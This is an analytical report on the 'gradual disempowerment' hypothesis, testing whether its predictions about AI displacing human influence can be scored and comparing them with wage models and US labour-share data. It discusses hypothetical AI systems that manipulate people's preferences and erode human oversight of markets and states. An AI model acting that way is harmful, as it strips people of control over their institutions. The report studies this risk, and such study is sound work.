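# Predictions and falsifiers in the gradual disempowerment literature

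## What gradual disempowerment claims and what makes a claim scoreable

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose control of its affairs as firms, governments and audiences replace human labour and thinking with artificial intelligence (AI). People would lose influence over the economy, culture and states bit by bit, even if no AI system rebelled or seized power. Proponents argue that the loss could be permanent and therefore count it among existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a comparably lasting ruin of humanity's prospects.

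Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues named the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. At the time, Kulveit worked in a research group at Charles University in Prague, Douglas at Telic Research, and Nora Ammann at the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder. David Krueger and David Duvenaud held posts at the universities of Montreal and Toronto, respectively. Deger Turan listed an affiliation with Metaculus, a website where people publish checkable predictions, in the form of probabilities for future events.

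The same six authors published a version in the proceedings of a large machine-learning conference that July. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave this version, *Position*, a firmer subtitle, "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", but still wrote in the abstract that the process "could lead" to catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique from August 2026, summarizes the thesis as "systemic drift", in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests and nobody can reverse it in practice.

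Whether the gradual disempowerment hypothesis can be scored is a separate question from whether it is true. A later reader can mark a claim right or wrong only if it is precise, but a precise claim may be false and a vague one true.

### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims. In plain words:

1. Large social systems such as markets and governments currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
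2. People keep these systems in line on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of hold weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
4. Markets and governments already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have.
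5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the rest.
6. If the drift goes far enough, and in several systems together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system, whether a society or an AI, satisfies what humans want. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as votes, strikes, boycotts and donations. Implicit alignment comes from institutions needing human work and cooperation, and the paper's example is a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can rely on finding one because farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas, mostly looking after their own interests, keep a long supply chain going, though nobody designed it to benefit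 coffee drinkers. The customer has money to spend mainly because he or she can also do useful work. To show how much the American economy depends on people as both consumers and workers, the paper cites consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour, which have stayed near 60% for over a century.

States depend on people in a similar way. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. If it recruits its police and soldiers from the population, it cannot abuse that population without limit, because soldiers can refuse orders or stand aside while someone else topples the regime. Culture has a cruder safeguard, because ideas needed people to hold and spread them, so ideologies that ruined their communities tended to disappear along with those communities.

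Kulveit and colleagues concede that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to see because nobody has ever observed its absence. The closest test case is the "rentier state", a country that gets its income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its taxpayers. Such states can become more independent of their citizens, which fits the authors' argument, but even the most autocratic of them still rely on people to staff their security forces.

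### How far the loss could go, and how it would spread

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

In the economy, relative disempowerment might look like a boom. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero and people live comfortably on investments or state payments, while more and more activity serves AI operations that have little to do with human wants. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. In culture, *Gradual Disempowerment* compares the relative version to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and media are in some ways livelier than ever but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In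 the absolute version, culture changes too fast for people to follow, or manipulates them. For states, the relative version may even bring lower crime and better services, and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft the law and to tell them what the law is. In the absolute version, citizens live under rules they cannot understand, and the state treats human decisions as a security risk.

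In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud gave historical examples of relative disempowerment. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly took no part in the giant new source of wealth that followed. Kings likewise began with absolute power and ended as figureheads.

Rising incomes are evidence against absolute disempowerment but not against relative disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity to mask. Even wages are not much help as a short-run test, because in a simplified model in their paper, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete.

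*Gradual Disempowerment* gives three reasons to doubt that healthy systems would rein in failing ones, as when a state regulates a market. First, systems can influence each other equally well for good and bad ends. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes. Second, rescuing one system can move the problem to another. If a state taxes AI profits and uses the proceeds to support its citizens, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Third, the pressure to adopt AI acts on every system at once. Companies lobby against regulation for the sake of future profits, while states race each other for economic and strategic advantage.

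The point about rescue makes some evidence hard to judge. A generous basic income could show that society had protected its members or that the burden had moved to the state. Both sides can cite it as support unless someone specifies beforehand how it would count.

### The test

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn how accurate predictions made ten or more years ahead had been, but found that past forecasts revealed little. Some were easy to check, such as a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would be 380 parts per million by 2000. Others were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, which didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast is. Still others were precise but hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, researchers later found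 two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Most forecasters also gave no numerical confidence, which makes their accuracy hard to interpret. Being right half the time is a poor result for someone who was 90% sure each time but a good one for someone who was 50% sure.

In this report, a claim is *scoreable* if it includes a quantity, a threshold, a deadline or triggering condition, a source that will settle the matter, and a probability. This test was devised for this report based on forecasting practice, and neither side of the dispute has agreed to it.

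Most of what makes a claim scoreable is already standard practice in writing forecasting questions. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, state a date, and plan for the source's disappearance. It also asks them to apply the "clairvoyance test", which it names after the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitely whether the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" does poorly on this test. Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

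A prediction needs precise terms so that people can agree on whether it came true. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* includes a 2016 bet about restaurants regularly selling meat grown from cell cultures. By late 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the terms didn't define "regularly" or "restaurant", and the bet went to an arbiter.

The table applies the test to two sentences about the same thing. Neither comes from the debate, and the numbers in the precise one are arbitrary.

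| | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | AI will make workers less important to the economy. | Labour's share of US GDP for 2035 will be below 50%, according to the Penn World Table as it stands on 31 December 2040. Probability: 30%. |
| Quantity | Unclear: pay, jobs or bargaining power? | Labour's share of GDP |
| Threshold | None | 50% |
| Deadline | None | Calendar year 2035 |
| Source | None | Penn World Table, an international economic dataset |
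| Probability | None | 30% |

Because the forecast states a probability, we can grade the forecaster as well as the claim. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe the usual method, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If labour's share falls below 50%, the forecaster who said 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it does not, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. One result is very weak evidence of skill, because a 30% event should happen about three times in ten. It takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

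A scoreable claim can still fail to distinguish gradual disempowerment from other views. If the share fell to 45%, a proponent of gradual disempowerment would feel vindicated, but so would an economist who thinks AI will enrich investors and leave humans in control of governments. So would someone worried about power concentration, in which a few people gain most of the power, rather than humans in general losing it to AI-run systems.

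It lacks *diagnostic* value, a term used in intelligence analysis. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of his advice to CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) compares weak evidence to a fever, which tells a doctor that the patient is ill but not which illness it is. He recommends asking, for each rival view, how probable the observation would be if that view were true. If proponents put the probability at 0.8 and sceptics at 0.2, the observation should multiply the odds in the proponents' favour by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If both say 0.8, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

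A precise question can also fail to measure what it was meant to measure. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Labour's share of GDP could similarly fail as a measure of human influence, since it could fall while people kept control through ownership or voting.

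### Four kinds of claim

A claim about the future can commit its author to a lot or to almost nothing, depending on its form. "Labour's share will fall below 50% by 2035" is a *prediction*, which can be checked in 2035 whatever else happens. "If AI does half of all paid office work, labour's share will fall below 50% within five years" is a *conditional prediction*. "Labour's share could fall below 50%" is a *possibility claim*. A *falsifier* is an observation, stated in advance, that the holder of a view agrees would count heavily against it. For example, a proponent might say, "If AI does half of all paid office work and labour's share is still near 60% ten years later, I was wrong about the mechanism."

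A prediction can be conditional without being evasive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought that most predictions in the natural sciences are conditional. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, neither of which is true of modern society. Popper also warned against confusing trends with laws, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. This is a problem for sceptics who take comfort from a century of stable labour shares, because Kulveit and colleagues describe such a change in conditions. Still, a conditional prediction can't be tested until its condition is met, and if the condition is vague, its author can always say that it hasn't been. A threshold such as "half of all paid office work" therefore needs a source and a counting method, just as the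 outcome does.

Possibility claims are harder to score. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Similarly, if a claim that something could happen has no date attached, the fact that it hasn't happened yet does not show that it never will. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and that forecasters whose predictions appear to have failed tend to say that the event almost happened or still will.

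The absence of disempowerment so far is only weak evidence against the prediction that it will happen. Suppose a proponent gives irreversible disempowerment a 2% chance of happening by 2030, and a sceptic gives it 0.1%. The proponent then gives a probability of 0.98 to it not happening by 2030, and the sceptic gives 0.999. The ratio is about 0.98, so if it doesn't happen, the odds should move towards the sceptic by roughly 2%. Critics who say that nothing has happened yet are correct, but this adds very little support to their view. Proponents have a different problem, which is that they can't confirm the loss of influence is irreversible, because no observation at any particular date can show that it will last forever.

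Evidence can still count against a possibility claim if it contradicts a step in the argument, for example by showing that states which no longer need their citizens' taxes treat those citizens just as well. A claim can also become testable later. Observers at first had no way to refute Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, but later astronomers found ways to test it.

Falsifiers are in one respect easier to offer than forecasts, because the person offering one need not say how likely it is. Popper insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". His critic Imre Lakatos replied that scientists don't really work that way. Astronomers once used Newton's laws to work out where an unseen planet must be, and found Neptune there. Lakatos argued that if they had found nothing, they would have blamed the atmosphere or the telescope long before they blamed Newton.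 This is a good reason to ask only that a falsifier count heavily against a view, not that it refute the view outright. Tetlock and colleagues similarly recommend that rival camps agree, before the results come in, to adjust their confidence according to whose expectations were borne out.

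## Sorting the 2025 paper's statements into predictions, conditionals and possibilities

Kulveit and colleagues make many statements about the future in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but give none of their own a date, threshold or probability. The paper's only dated forecast is a quotation from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. None of the statements can be scored as written, though some would need only a number or two and others would have to be reformulated.

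The table paraphrases twelve of the paper's statements. It records how strongly the authors word each one, what it depends on, and what a judge would most need added. All twelve also lack a probability and a source that would settle them, so the last column omits both.

| Kind | Statement | Wording | Condition | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Decision-makers at all levels face pressure to reduce human involvement | will soon | None | How soon; what counts as pressure |
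| Prediction | Those who resist the pressure lose their place to those who don't | will eventually | None | Deadline; what losing one's place means |
| Conditional | Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind competitors | would likely | AI makes better and faster business decisions | Size of the gap; deadline |
| Conditional | Labour's share of GDP "gradually tends toward zero" | flat, but inside a scenario | AI takes over most human work | Speed; a level by a date |
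| Conditional | Wages rise, then collapse before full automation | flat, but inside a model | Machines take over every task | Length of the process; size of the fall |
| Conditional | States that live mainly on taxes on AI profits have little incentive to represent citizens | will | AI profits replace wages as the tax base | A measure of responsiveness |
| Conditional | The mechanisms that make institutions serve people start to break down | will begin to | AI has begun to displace people | How much displacement; how much breakdown |
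| Conditional | Measures that limit AI serve mostly as stopgaps | mostly | The incentive to get round them persists | How long a stopgap lasts |
| Conditional | People end up disempowered | would likely | Several social systems drift from human wishes together | A measure of drift |
| Possibility | Elections continue but matter less | possible, in a scenario | Politicians depend on AI to make and interpret law | A measure of how much votes matter |
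| Possibility | The loss of influence becomes effectively irreversible | could | Failures in different systems reinforce one another | A test of irreversibility |
| Possibility | Humanity goes extinct or suffers something similar | could plausibly | Disempowerment is global and permanent | Deadline |

### Pressure and competition

The prediction that decision-makers will soon face pressure is safe, but it doesn't help test the gradual disempowerment thesis. Employers have had reasons to replace workers with machines since the Industrial Revolution, and someone who rejects the thesis could still expect AI to add to those reasons.

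The prediction that resisters will lose their place is much bolder, but the word "eventually" makes it hard to falsify. A newspaper that kept people in charge and did well for thirty years would not contradict it. The authors also apply the prediction to government, culture and even social life as well as to business, and its meaning outside markets is unclear. A firm can go bankrupt, but a court has no rival court that could take its cases.

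The statement about firms with strict human oversight is narrower and much closer to being scoreable. The argument is that AI systems will come to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and similar matters, so a firm that waits for human approval will fall behind its competitors. A researcher could compare profits at firms in the same industry that do and do not require such approval. But Kulveit and colleagues would have to say what makes oversight strict, how large a gap they expect, and by when. They would also have to exclude industries where the law requires oversight at every firm, because no firm there can gain an advantage by dropping it.

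### Labour's share and the wage path

A share that "gradually tends toward zero" can be 55%, 40% or 20% in any given year, and can even rise for a while, so no single year's figure contradicts the claim. The claim would be false if the share always stayed above some positive level, and at least one economic model gives conditions under which it would.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economy that combines thinking work and physical work according to the formula

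Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

where Y is output, A is productivity, C and P are the amounts of thinking and physical work, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much physical work matters. Suppose computing power grows without limit and machines do all the thinking, but at least one essential physical task still needs people. Under perfect competition, labour's share then settles at β. If β were 0.3, workers would keep 30% of national income however cheap thinking became. The exact figure depends heavily on the formula, which fixes each kind of work's share of income by assumption. Still, "toward zero" needs a condition that the phrase leaves out, namely that machines also take over the essential physical jobs, or that those jobs stop earning much.

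The wage path comes from a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce in their first figure. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break all human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) Machines take over the tasks that need the least computation first. Because the economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another, people who do the remaining tasks are scarce and well paid. At first, automation raises both productivity and wages. Past a certain point, there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do, so some must compete with machines, and wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

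According to the caption in *Gradual Disempowerment*, machines take over all tasks in "a fixed amount of time". Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios reach full automation in 20 years and in 5, the ends of a range that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. In the 5-year scenario, wages collapse after about 3 years. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the wage falls from about 1.40 units to 0.50, a drop of nearly two-thirds. Kulveit and colleagues could have used these figures to state a scoreable conditional, such as "if machines take over all tasks within 20 years, average wages will end up at least 60% below where they began". They did not commit themselves to anything so specific, understandably, since Korinek and Suh chose the numbers to illustrate a mechanism.

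Korinek and Suh also ran two scenarios in which wages do not collapse for good. In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep rising. In the other, a burst of automation pushes wages down, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and wages start growing again around the ninth year. A wage collapse would therefore not show that full automation was near. Korinek likewise argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may fall because automation moves too quickly, even if it never reaches every task.

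Nor do wages and labour's share have to move together. Where some tasks always remain beyond machines, the outcome in Korinek and Suh's model depends on a race between automation and the build-up of capital, such as machines and computers. Putting their parameter values into their formulas gives these results:

| Share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Wages in the long run | Labour's share in the long run |
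|---|---|---|
| 1% | Grow by 2% a year | About 57%, down from 66% at the start |
| 12% | Grow by 12% a year, while output grows by 18% | Falls towards zero |
| More than 18% | Stagnate at a low level | Falls towards zero |

The middle row departs from the text of Korinek and Suh's proposition, where they write that labour's share goes to one. Their wording looks like a slip, because labour's share must fall if wages grow more slowly than output.

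Wages are also a poor test in the middle row, where workers get steadily richer while their share of the economy disappears. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a milder version of this pattern in a different model. A 10% increase in the stock of AI raises wages by about 0.35% and output by about 1.38%, and lowers labour's share by about 1%. In that model, labour's share falls once the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another, passes 1, but wages fall only once it passes about 3. Rising wages are therefore not evidence against the claim about labour's share, and a falling share does not show that the wage collapse is coming.

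### States, elections and stopgaps

The claim about states has a condition that a judge could check. "Mainly" presumably means more than half, and governments publish where their revenue comes from, although someone would have to decide which company profits count as AI profits. The outcome is harder to check because nobody can observe an incentive directly, and a state with little incentive to represent its citizens might still do so because of its constitution, its habits or its officials' beliefs. To be checkable, the claim would have to be about behaviour, for example that such a state will adopt policies with majority support less often than it used to.

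The claim that helpful mechanisms "will begin to break down" once AI "has begun to displace humans" is much harder to test. One could say that the condition was met when a translator first lost a job to AI, and almost any institutional failure since then could be counted as the beginning of a breakdown.

Kulveit and colleagues and their critics both expect elections to continue, so continued elections are not evidence for either side. They disagree about what effect elections will have. A test would have to look at something like whether a new governing party still changes spending and law as much as new governing parties did before. It would take several elections and would have to account for parties that simply agree with each other.

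"Gradual Disempowerment" treats several measures as stopgaps, including compulsory human oversight, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue. These measures give up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to evade them. Restrictions that give up more value should therefore erode sooner, which is a better prediction than the word "stopgap" provides. One could test it within a decade or two by tracking a set of rules in different countries.

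Korinek and Suh's model suggests that a restriction could work as long as people kept it in place. If society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation also helps workers, but it means giving up a growing fraction of output. That should worry defenders of such rules, because on Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, the growing loss gives people more reason to abandon them. The model can't settle whether voters and governments would continue to accept that loss.

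Permanence is one of the possibility claims at the bottom of the table. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) breaks it into two parts. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, and they must have no realistic means of ever getting it back. Surveys and economic data could provide evidence about whether people have lost influence. No observation could confirm that they have no way to regain it, but a recovery would refute that claim.

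### What changed in the conference version

The abstract and plain-language summary of the July 2025 version add no date, threshold or probability. The summary repeats the statements that pressures will come "soon" and that those who resist will "eventually" lose out. It still calls the risk of disempowerment "substantial", which could mean 5% or 50%.

Two changes in the abstract affect what Kulveit and colleagues are committed to. In January, they wrote that AI systems may pursue outcomes people don't want to the extent that markets and governments reward those outcomes. In July, they wrote that AI "may amplify existing misalignments with human preferences". The later wording presupposes that the misalignments exist instead of leaving their extent open, which makes the claim slightly firmer. It is still a statement of possibility because of the word "may".

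The abstract also now refers to institutions' implicit alignment with human "preferences" instead of "interests". This makes the claim easier to measure, because researchers can ask people what they prefer, whereas someone has to judge what is in their interest. But it creates a problem, because the paper also warns of AI-made culture manipulating its audience. If AI systems change what people want, institutions could satisfy everyone's preferences perfectly while nobody had any influence over those institutions.

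### Can the thesis hide from the evidence?

Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity and better public services to mask the loss, and they warn in their conclusion that the harm may be hard to recognize in advance. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the evidence a sceptic could otherwise cite. Rising incomes, strong growth, falling crime and regular elections would be reassuring on most views of politics, but here they count for little.

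*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also warns that subtle decreases in human control might escape detection until people have already ceded authority. It attributes part of the problem to the lack of a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems. It suggests that as the concept becomes clearer, studies that follow the same systems over time might detect disempowerment before the worst effects arrive.

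Prosperity can mask the outcome, which makes the thesis hard to test early, but the proposed mechanism, that institutions serve people partly because they need them, is still falsifiable. If this is right, responsiveness should decline first and furthest where the need for people has declined most, and one can test this by comparing industries, regions and countries long before automation is complete. "Gradual Disempowerment" itself proposes ways to measure human influence, which assumes that its loss would be detectable.

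*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a paper on a related worry, commits to such a pattern. It examines the hypothesis that reliance on AI erodes the stock of knowledge a society shares. It predicts that people will contribute less to that stock in fields where AI is accurate and where they made the effort mainly for a practical payoff. It predicts little or no decline in fields where licensing, reputation or professional standards keep people engaged. Either a uniform decline or uniform stability would count against the theory. The paper includes these conditions because "a hypothesis that cannot fail is not a contribution to forecasting". Kulveit and colleagues did not make a similarly uneven prediction, although their premises would have allowed one.

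The claim about manipulation is the one part of the thesis that could make it unfalsifiable. Suppose that in 2045 most people say they are content and feel in control of their government. If a proponent replies that AI-made culture taught them to feel that way, but would also have treated widespread discontent as confirmation, no survey could count against the thesis. Evidence that does not depend on how people feel would avoid this problem, such as whether officials carry out the result of a referendum that is expensive for the companies running AI systems.

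### What the argument would rule out

*Gradual Disempowerment* does not list observations that would count heavily against it, but its premises imply some. The following are inferences from the six claims, not the authors' commitments.

- A state gets most of its revenue from AI and no longer needs people to staff its army or police, yet for decades it goes on changing its policies when voters want it to. This would be the most damaging observation, because it would show that votes can control a state without the help of implicit alignment.
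- Firms that insist on human approval for major decisions hold their market share for twenty years against rivals that don't, with no law or subsidy protecting them.
- A costly restriction on AI survives several changes of government, and evasion does not increase as the cost grows.
- A state taxes AI profits, supports its citizens with the money, and remains as responsive to them as before, so that the rescue does not just move the problem.
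- A country whose citizens had clearly lost influence to AI-run institutions gets it back by ordinary political means.

The conditions need to be specified as carefully as the outcomes. Proponents can fairly discount oil-rich autocracies because those still need soldiers, but they could give the same reply indefinitely, since people will probably always do some jobs. Both sides would therefore have to agree beforehand how little human work would satisfy the condition. They could also agree to give some weight to partial evidence. If a government's dependence on wage taxes fell by half and its responsiveness did not change, the thesis ought to lose some credibility, even if the army still employed people.

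Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as "global", which also rules out some outcomes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, reads the paper as a forecast of a fairly uniform slide and expects countries to diverge instead. He thinks the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could each produce a different path from that of the lightly regulated United States. Divergence for a decade or two would not count much against Kulveit and colleagues' view, because they expect competition between states to put those that hold back at a disadvantage. It would be strong evidence against their view if a large country kept people in charge for fifty years without falling behind economically or militarily.

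Jedlička also expects resistance, citing the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who won rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička complains that the paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse. This is somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues consider whether healthy institutions could rein in failing ones, and give reasons for doubt. Jedlička also reads the paper as assuming that AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolution. If so, riots and strikes would fit both views, but a movement that forced governments into a lasting, large-scale reversal of automation would fit only Jedlička's.

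## The indicators proponents named and the data behind them

Kulveit and colleagues name about ten indicators in the economy, culture and politics that should change if people are losing influence over their institutions, but set no threshold for any of them. They concede that measurement is hard, partly because many of these systems have no outside standard to compare them with. Statistical agencies already publish only one of the indicators, labour's share of GDP, in the form Kulveit and colleagues ask for.

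The table gives the direction of change that would suggest disempowerment, which the paper mostly leaves readers to infer. "None cited" means that the paper cites no existing data, though some may exist.

| Indicator | Direction that suggests disempowerment | Existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Down | Official figures, under several definitions |
| AI's share of GDP | Up | National accounts have no line for income earned by AI |
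| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Up | None cited; would need surveys or company disclosures |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | Up | None cited; payment records rarely show who or what decided |
| Wealth of AI-heavy industries relative to human-centred ones | Up | Industry accounts exist, but someone must sort the industries |
| Human-made share of widely consumed content | Down | Audience figures exist; reliable labels for who made what mostly don't |
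| Close relationships between people and AI | Up, in number or depth | Partial, from studies of chatbot use |
| Complexity of legislation | Up | Laws are public, so anyone can compute a measure |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Up | None cited; security forces keep much of this secret |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Down | Surveys and policy records exist, but no agreed way to combine them |

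### Problems with the list

Kulveit and colleagues want AI's share of GDP to be measured separately from those of labour and capital. Suppose a law firm used to pay people $1 million a year to draft contracts and now pays $20,000 for an AI service to do it. AI's contribution could be counted as the $20,000 the firm pays or the $1 million the work used to cost. If competition then forces the firm to cut its prices, most of the $1 million disappears from GDP. AI could therefore do most of a country's work while accounting for a small share of its GDP, so a low share would not be very reassuring.

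Counting corporate decisions requires a rule about who made them. If an executive approves 98 of every 100 AI recommendations, the AI made none of the decisions if we count by who signed them, but nearly all if we count by who proposed them. The same problem affects the security forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts how, in September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles to the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov. He correctly judged it a false alarm, which had been triggered by sunlight reflecting off clouds. Staffing records would have shown a human in charge that night whether or not Petrov was willing to overrule the system.

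One could instead count how often people reject a system's advice, but a low rate might mean either that they defer to it too much or that it is usually right. It would be more informative to count how often they reject advice that later proves wrong.

For culture, the words "widely consumed" matter because a count of songs and a count of listening hours could give opposite results. This would happen if AI made 90% of new songs but listeners spent 90% of their time on songs by people. The paper also proposes testing whether AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies. These tests would measure what AI can do and may give a useful warning, but they can't show that anyone has lost influence.

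The paper proposes the complexity of legislation as a stand-in for whether people can understand the law. Complexity is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because laws can grow longer for reasons unrelated to AI. The indicator could also improve while human influence declined, if an AI system wrote short, clear laws that citizens understood but had not helped to shape.

The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is the indicator closest to the thesis. A researcher could compare what majorities say they want in surveys with what governments do. A close match would normally suggest that voters are in control, but manipulation could also produce one. To rule that out, the researcher would need to know whether opinion or policy changed first, and what caused that change.

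Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how influence passes between systems, for example through AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation. This is a good idea because their argument depends on failures spreading from one system to another. But companies have long used money to win favourable laws, so evidence that AI companies lobby successfully would not distinguish this thesis from an ordinary complaint about corporate power.

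### Nobody has settled the thresholds

The paper lists three research questions about measurement: how to tell helpful AI assistance from the displacement of human influence, where the "key thresholds or tipping points" lie, and how to measure whether countermeasures work. Seventeen months later, in June 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* repeated all three almost word for word as research priorities. It proposes no thresholds, even though it covers only military AI, where one might expect them to be easier to define.

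Whether AI assists people or displaces them has to be settled first, because the answer determines whether a rise in AI use is a bad sign. A doctor who uses AI to check every diagnosis may have more control over her patients' treatment than before, or much less. Until it is known which, greater use of AI in medicine is not evidence for or against disempowerment.

### Labour's share of income

The paper's baseline for labour's share, about 60%, comes from the Penn World Table. Kulveit and colleagues note that the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed the share's stability among his "stylized facts" about economic growth in 1961. Two official American measures are now well below that baseline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of business output at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's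 *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (the total income earned from producing GDP). On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

These figures measure different things, so they do not show that labour's share has fallen from 60% to 50%. The bureau's series covers businesses outside farming, so it omits government. The Commerce Department's figure counts employees' pay and benefits but not what self-employed people earn from their own work. A forecast that "labour's share will fall below 50%" has therefore already come true on one official measure, but would require a fall of about ten points on the measure behind the paper's baseline.

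The best way to check whether the labor share is changing unusually is to stay within one data series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure averaged 55.6% over the decade so far and fell from 54.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 53.8% in the third, according to Fortune's *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*. It was 53.8% again in the fourth quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). For the first quarter of 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported a preliminary 54.1%, which the bureau later lowered to 53.7% (Quartz, 2026). The second-quarter figure was 52.8%, according to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026).

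The share is now 2.9 points below the decade's average and 1.9 points below its level five quarters earlier. Changes of less than about one point mean little, since the share fell by 0.8 points in a single quarter of 2025 and one revision moved it by 0.4. The preliminary 54.1% was reported as an all-time low even though the bureau had already published 53.8% for each of the two previous quarters, presumably because it had since revised those figures upward.

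Each of the last five quarters was reported as the lowest since 1947. These five records are much closer to one piece of evidence than to five, because almost every new reading sets a record when a series is drifting down.

Some arithmetic shows where the latest fall came from. Labour's share is total pay divided by the value of output. Dividing both by hours worked and adjusting for prices gives

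labour's share = real hourly pay ÷ output per hour

so the share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than real pay. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour grew by 2.4% and real hourly pay by 0.7%. The difference, 1.7% of a share of about 54%, is roughly 0.9 points. This is close to the published fall of 1.1 points, and revisions and different price indexes could explain the rest.

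Workers were therefore slightly better paid than a year earlier but received a smaller share of what they produced. Relative disempowerment would look like this in its early stages, but so does any period when pay lags behind productivity. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the latest quarter, with no increase in hours worked, but one quarter does not establish a trend. In manufacturing, output per hour fell slightly over the year.

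The labor share would have to fall by much more than two or three points to stand out as evidence for gradual disempowerment, since it drops by about nine points even in Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario. If it kept falling as fast as it has over the past five quarters, it would reach 40% in early 2035. Noise and revisions could no longer plausibly explain the fall by then, but researchers would still have to ask who controlled the income that workers had lost.

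Consumer spending might help to answer that, but Kulveit and colleagues don't list it as an indicator, which seems like an oversight. If the income that workers lost went to investors or the state, and people still spent it, consumer spending could stay near its usual 70% of GDP. If the economy turned towards AI operations that served nobody's wants, that share should fall. A boom in building data centres would also lower it for a while, so the test would be whether the fall outlasted the construction.

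### Jobs and AI use at work

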